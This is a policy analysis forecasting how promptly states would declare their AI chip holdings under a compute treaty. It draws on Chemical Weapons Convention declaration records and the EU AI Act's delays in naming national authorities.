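Countries with many AI chips would find them more easily than they found their chemicals. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, and a few cloud and AI companies own a large share of the chips, so an American authority could get most of its national total from a short list of firms. Britain, by contrast, needs figures from more than 250 organisations to calculate its national totals for Schedule 2 chemicals alone. Chips can also be counted individually, often have serial numbers, and don't need to be adjusted for concentration. Small countries may find the task harder, because their chips could belong to organisations that don't see themselves as part of an industry, such as a bank, a ministry or a university.

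Rented computing capacity has no good parallel in the chemical record, because a cloud company's customers may be the only ones who know what its chips are doing. This could badly delay any declaration of how the chips are used, though it wouldn't much delay a register of the chips themselves.

Foreign ownership adds a risk that chips are declared more than once or not at all. If a Norwegian site holds chips that belong to an American company and serve a French customer, all three governments could declare them, or each could assume that another had. Requiring the state where the chips are located to declare them would solve most of this. Movements between states would remain a problem, because governments disagreed on most of the chemical transfers that the OPCW could compare, even though each transfer involved only two governments.

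Secrecy explains few of the missing chemical declarations, but it would probably matter more for AI. Members of the Convention have given up chemical weapons, so a complete declaration exposes no lawful arsenal, whereas armed forces may lawfully use AI. Harack and colleagues plan for the case in which a treaty covers even the secret AI work of militaries and intelligence agencies. They regard the conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements. A government might resolve it by declaring on time but leaving out its military sites, which would omit the chips its rivals most want to know about.

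Companies can object to much milder disclosures. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, asked the EU to protect business confidentiality in a scheme that mainly collects data on the energy use and sustainability of data centres.

AI compute thresholds would go out of date much faster than the Convention's lists of chemicals. Those lists did not change for more than twenty years, and even so, many states were slow to update their laws after the first major change. An AI threshold might need revision every year or two. Revisions would hardly affect the largest companies, whose clusters are far above any likely threshold, but small states would have to keep checking whether they still had nothing to declare.

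Staff shortages would also be a bigger problem for small states, because MIRI's draft agreement requires updates every 90 days instead of once a year. Even rich governments are short of people for AI regulation. The European Commission's AI Office had only about 40 people in its safety unit in autumn 2026, and limits on staff and budgets had hampered enforcement, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

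Objections to Resolution 1540 did little lasting damage because the objectors mostly complied. An AI treaty faces a harder problem because its most important potential member, the United States, is the main objector. The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, and Trump has called the risk of human extinction from AI a "hoax". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that EU officials renewed their push for a global agreement after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but expect it to take time.

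### A forecast in states and in chips

In November 1998, 18 months after the Convention took effect, 40 of the 116 members whose initial declarations were due (34 per cent) still owed an industry declaration. Three quarters of the members had joined at the start and the rest later. If a compute treaty had 100 members who joined in the same pattern, and all their initial declarations were due, the same rate would mean that 34 of them had sent no declaration of their chips after 18 months.

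A longer deadline would raise the share of governments that declare on time. The Convention allowed 30 days, whereas MIRI's draft allows 120. After 60 days, 39 of the Convention's 87 founding members (45 per cent) had sent at least part of a declaration, and by the end of 1997, after about 245 days, 68 (78 per cent) had. If governments worked at the same pace whatever the deadline, between 45 and 78 per cent of founding members would send at least part of a declaration within 120 days. Some governments start only when a deadline approaches, so the share could be lower.

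Counting chips gives a very different result. Suppose the 100 members hold all of the world's AI compute, with 75 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China, roughly their shares in the 2025 list of AI supercomputers. Another 18 middle-sized holders share 9 per cent, and 80 small holders share the last 1 per cent. Nobody has measured how the 10 per cent outside the United States and China is divided, but the main result barely depends on it.

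| Members that have not declared | Members that have declared | Share of chips declared |
|---|---|---|
| 34 small holders | 66 | 99.6% |
| 18 middle-sized and 16 small holders | 66 | 90.8% |
| The United States and 33 small holders | 66 | 24.6% |
| China alone | 99 | 85% |
| The United States alone | 99 | 25% |

The case in which the United States and 33 small holders fail to declare is closest to 1998, when the United States and many other states, most of them small, had not submitted industry declarations. An official could correctly report that 66 per cent of members had declared without revealing that three quarters of the chips were undeclared.

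The length of a delay matters as well as the number of chips. If all 80 small holders declared nothing, 1 per cent of the world's chips would be undeclared. If the gap is measured as share multiplied by time, they would have to declare nothing for 75 months to match a one-month delay by the United States, and for 225 years to match another American delay of three years.

Suppose instead that every member's declaration had the same 34 per cent chance of being missing. On average, 34 per cent of chips would then be undeclared, but the actual share would be at most 25 per cent if the United States had declared and at least 75 per cent if it hadn't. The forecast for chips therefore depends mostly on whether the United States declares.

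For most rich states, 34 per cent is probably too high, because few of them made their chemical declarations more than a few months late. It may be too low for the United States, unless Congress legislates first. Even then, the departments would have at least as much to disagree about in an AI law as they did in the chemical weapons act.

All of this assumes that the United States joins the treaty. If it stayed out, even perfect compliance could cover only about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

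A higher threshold would raise the expected share of on-time declarations by exempting the states most likely to be late. If only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents counted, perhaps 30 states would have something to declare. About 92 per cent of states with Schedule 2 or 3 chemical plants send their annual declarations on time. They are a reasonable guide to how the 30 would behave once the system was established, which would mean about 28 declaring on time.

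### When small states matter

A small state could host a site that matters, even though weighting by chips can make such states look harmless. By the figures in MIRI's draft, a site with 5,000 H100s running at half speed could reach the draft's threshold for banned training in less than a week. Its chips would cost about $155 million, which a foreign company could afford more easily than many host governments. Harack and colleagues also plan for the possibility of training large models across several small data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case an undeclared site would not need to be large to matter.

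Silent states could also serve as transit points. Suppose a seller's government declares the export of 2,000 chips to a country that has never sent a declaration, and a dealer there ships them on to a third country. The international body would know about the first shipment but not the second. With 34 silent members, most of them silent because an official had changed jobs or a bill had stalled, it would have little reason to suspect that country.

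It would therefore make sense to rank states that have not filed declarations by how many chips suppliers have recently shipped to them, compared with what their universities and companies could plausibly use. A country that received 2,000 chips in a month should get a call before one that received 50 in five years, whatever their shares of the world total.

### Have governments become faster? The EU's AI authorities

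The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a recent test of the first step, which is naming a responsible office. Each of the 27 member states had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale. A notifying authority approves and oversees the bodies that test certain high-risk systems before sale.

Most EU governments were late to name their authorities under the AI Act, even though they had advantages that small members of the Chemical Weapons Convention lacked. They are fairly rich, they had a year's notice, and the European Commission can open legal proceedings against states that fail to name an authority, as its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains.

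*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), a study from a French research group on AI regulation, gives the earliest count. The counts of contact points come from *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* (Kroet, 2025) and *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament briefing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, tracks which states have named both authorities.

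| Date | What the count measures | Members out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | A published plan or draft for the authorities | 14 |
| 2 August 2025 (deadline) | Both authorities named | 6 at most |
| September 2025 | A contact point on the Commission's list | 7 |
| March 2026 | A contact point on the Commission's list | 8 |
| 17 June 2026 | Both authorities named | 9 |

The figure for the deadline, 22 per cent of members, is an upper limit calculated from the Future of Life Institute's country notes. Nine states had named both authorities by June 2026, but the laws of three of them (Finland, Italy and Slovenia) took effect only after the deadline. The other six are Cyprus, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania and Malta. Some of these may also have been late, since Ireland didn't announce its authorities until September.

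Other sources give different numbers. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, says that all EU members complied. It probably counts the many existing regulators of products such as machinery and medical devices, which Pinto left out unless a national law or draft named them for the AI Act. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found some kind of governance structure in every EU member except Bulgaria by September 2026. But its database includes Austria's AI service desk, while the Future of Life Institute's tracker shows that Austria had not formally appointed an authority as of June.

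The Commission's own list errs in the other direction. It lags behind national decisions, as Cabas Arráiz warns. In one undated version, three of the eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) were still awaiting final national adoption.

Denmark shows how hard it can be to tell whether a state met the deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Danish law named both authorities with effect from the day of the deadline. The Commission's undated list has a blank for Denmark. A year after the deadline, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that the country had still not named a national supervisor. The article concerns rules on chatbots and manipulated images that had just begun to apply, so the earlier law may not cover them. If Denmark doesn't count, at most five states met the deadline.

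The delays here have familiar causes. Germany had a draft before its 2025 federal election, but the new cabinet didn't adopt a bill until February 2026. The law took effect on 29 July (Telecompaper, *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*), 361 days after the deadline. Poland's lower house passed its bill only in June 2026.

States did much better on another duty in the same law. They had to identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection offices, and by June 2026 all 27 had done so. Their wealth, lawyers and incentives were the same in both cases, so the most likely explanation is that identifying existing bodies is easy, while giving a regulator new powers usually requires a law. This suggests that states would quickly name a contact office for AI compute but take much longer to give it the power to demand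 figures.

By November 1998, 18 months after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 37 of its 87 founding members (43 per cent) had reported legal measures. The EU's figure is lower, at 33 per cent, but it comes only ten and a half months after the deadline, so its members may yet do better. In May 2026 the EU also amended the AI Act and postponed some rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late and national governance was still incomplete, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). An AI treaty would need technical standards too, for instance on how to convert new chips into H100-equivalents.

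### The EU's data centre reports

The nearest existing equivalent to an AI compute declaration is the energy report that data centre operators must submit to a European database under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024 and the second by 15 May 2025, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's European association, EUDCA.

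The EU duty applied to operators even in countries that had not yet properly written the directive into national law, an advantage that a treaty would normally lack. But a government's delay could still block the data. Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* explains that an operator in Ireland reports to the Irish regulator, which passes the information to the Commission.

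That system's failure in Ireland mattered because data centres use a large and growing share of the country's energy. Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* describes criticism of the country's difficulty in collecting the information. The Irish government replied that it was working with the industry and the Commission to improve the reporting process. Ireland also appears among the few EU members that had named both of their AI authorities by June 2026, so a state can name the required authorities and still struggle to gather the figures.

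The Irish case suggests that the first round had gaps, but it can't show how large they were across the EU. Measuring them would require an independent count of every data centre that should have reported, because the database contains only those that did. An AI treaty would have the same problem unless sales records were used to estimate how many chips were missing from declarations.

Processing the data also took time. EY's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), the first technical report on the scheme, is dated June 2025. The European Commission published an analysis of the 2024 data in July, ten months after the operators' deadline. Under MIRI's draft, states would have sent three more updates in those ten months.

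### Limits of the comparison

The 1998 rate could be too optimistic for AI. Most of the states that had not declared by then probably had nothing to declare, whereas at a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents most states would have chips to find. States also had more than four years to prepare between signing the Convention in January 1993 and when it took effect, while an AI treaty negotiated after a frightening incident might allow only months.

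The same incident could also make governments act much faster. A government that feared superintelligent AI might pass an emergency law within weeks. The chemical record offers little evidence of how states behave when they are frightened, because few people in 1997 thought that a late declaration from Suriname endangered the world.

The EU's record on authorities may be too pessimistic a guide to compute declarations. Its market surveillance authorities can demand source code and impose fines, so governments had to give them much broader powers than an office that counts chips would need. Ministries argue about which of them gets such powers, so a narrow declaration law might pass more easily.

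Better technology is unlikely to change the forecast much. Governments can now use AI to draft bills and match records, but nearly all the members without a chemical weapons law already had a draft, and the EU's members finished late even with modern tools.

The same delay in declaring does more harm when the thing declared changes quickly. A chemical plant declared 18 months late is usually still there. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year, after 18 months an undeclared cluster could train a model that would have needed about five times as many chips at the start of that period.

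### Laws before the treaty takes effect

The treaty could include a rule that it takes effect only once states with, say, 90 per cent of the world's AI compute have passed their laws and named the departments responsible. With the shares used here, that would require both the United States and China. Of the rules that might change the forecast, this one would probably help most, because it could keep deadlines from starting to run before the largest holders were ready.

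The Chemical Weapons Convention's founding members that reported laws early were also far more punctual with their declarations, though the laws explain only part of the difference. Giving states time to prepare isn't enough. A week before the EU's deadline for the AI authorities, 21 of its 27 members had not submitted an implementing law.

A chip-based condition might keep the treaty from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not taken effect. A chip-based condition would give Congress and the Chinese government a veto each, and either could block the treaty by not passing a bill. Negotiators could limit the damage by letting states submit voluntary declarations in the meantime.

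### Compulsory nil declarations

If every state had to reply, silence would always be a breach, and officials would not have to guess what it meant. OPCW figures for chemical activity in 2023 show how much silence the present rule allows. The organisation received 76 declarations by the deadline, eight of them nil. If all 193 members had owed a reply, those 76 would have made the on-time rate 39 per cent instead of 77.

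States do eventually comply with such a rule, as every member except Tonga has done with the compulsory initial declaration.

A nil declaration is of little use if the government hasn't checked that it is true. A busy official could submit the same one every year while a university was buying servers. The form should therefore require the government to list what it checked, such as customs records or purchases by public laboratories. A yearly declaration, rather than a quarterly one, would be enough for a state with no chips.

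### Checks against suppliers' sales records

The international body could use chip makers' invoices to fill in part of each state's declaration in advance, as well as to find mistakes afterwards. It would ask the government to confirm or correct the entries it had filled in. The OPCW had some success with a similar method, sending governments reports on chemical plants they might have overlooked.

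Chips should also be easier to match than chemicals, because a serial number either appears on both lists or doesn't, whereas states may declare some chemical quantities only as a range. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records with intelligence, whistleblower reports and data on electricity use, which could help find chips that have moved since they were sold.

Existing AI rules show why an outside check is useful. In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations noted that the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act depend on self-declarations, and urged EU leaders to verify what AI companies state about their own compute use.

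Suppliers may refuse to hand over records that reveal their best customers, and the problem is worse between rival countries. China would have to let an international body see whom Huawei supplies, and the United States would have to do the same for Nvidia. A legitimate resale would look like a missing chip until somebody reported it. If few dealers reported resales, the body would face thousands of mismatches, much as the OPCW does with chemical transfers.

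### Thresholds that update automatically

National laws could refer to the treaty's current threshold instead of copying the number. If the treaty body then lowered the threshold from 16 to 8, the duty to report would change everywhere on the same day. The slow response to the 2020 change in Schedule 1 is strong evidence that waiting for each parliament to change its law takes too long.

The EU has gone further for the most powerful AI models, which the Commission supervises directly, and no national parliament has to act on each new model. Marcelin explains that a model can come under the stricter rules if it reaches a set level of capability or if the Commission designates it.

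States accept this from the Commission because they have already given EU institutions power over much of their law. Elsewhere, some constitutions may not allow an international body to change what counts as an offence. Owners also need to know the rule in advance, since a change could put a small firm in breach of the law overnight even if it had bought nothing. Making changes on a fixed date each year, with several months' notice, would give owners time to prepare but would not solve the constitutional problem.

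### Early assistance

Help for governments would do the most good before a treaty on AI compute took effect. Much of the OPCW's help under its 2003 plan came too late for governments to pass a bill by the deadline. The European Commission's help came even later. *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that five days before the deadline for states to designate their AI authorities, the Commission was pressing them to speed up and had given them guidance and a detailed template for assessing their readiness.

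The record also suggests that giving officials a list of probable chip owners would save them more work than another workshop, and that a short model law would cover most small states. Both would cost little compared with the data centres.

However, assistance does little when a government doesn't want to act. States that received drafting help from the OPCW were no more likely than others to have a law twenty years later. If the forecast above is right, helping small states would also barely change the share of chips declared. It would mainly help by reducing the number of states that submit no declaration, where someone could hide a site or a shipment.

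### Trade limits on states that don't declare

A treaty could stop new shipments of AI chips to members with overdue declarations. Because so few companies make these chips, this would be easier to enforce than a ban on common chemicals, and it would give finance and science ministers a reason to care about the declaration. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining their agreement, and imposing economic sanctions on states that need more persuasion.

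There is no direct evidence that halting shipments to countries that fail to declare would work. The Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, but no member has lost trade for failing to declare. In the EU, the possibility of legal proceedings didn't get most governments to name their AI authorities on time, but this shows only that a distant threat is weak. A halt to shipments might work better because it would be quicker and more certain than a court case.

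It would also fall hardest on poor states, which could lose access to chips over a clerical failure. That would confirm the old complaint that rich states use such rules to keep technology from poor ones. Some buyers would turn to smugglers, and their chips would disappear from the records. A milder version could suspend only large shipments, after several reminders and an offer of help. Even this would put almost no pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose delay would matter most.
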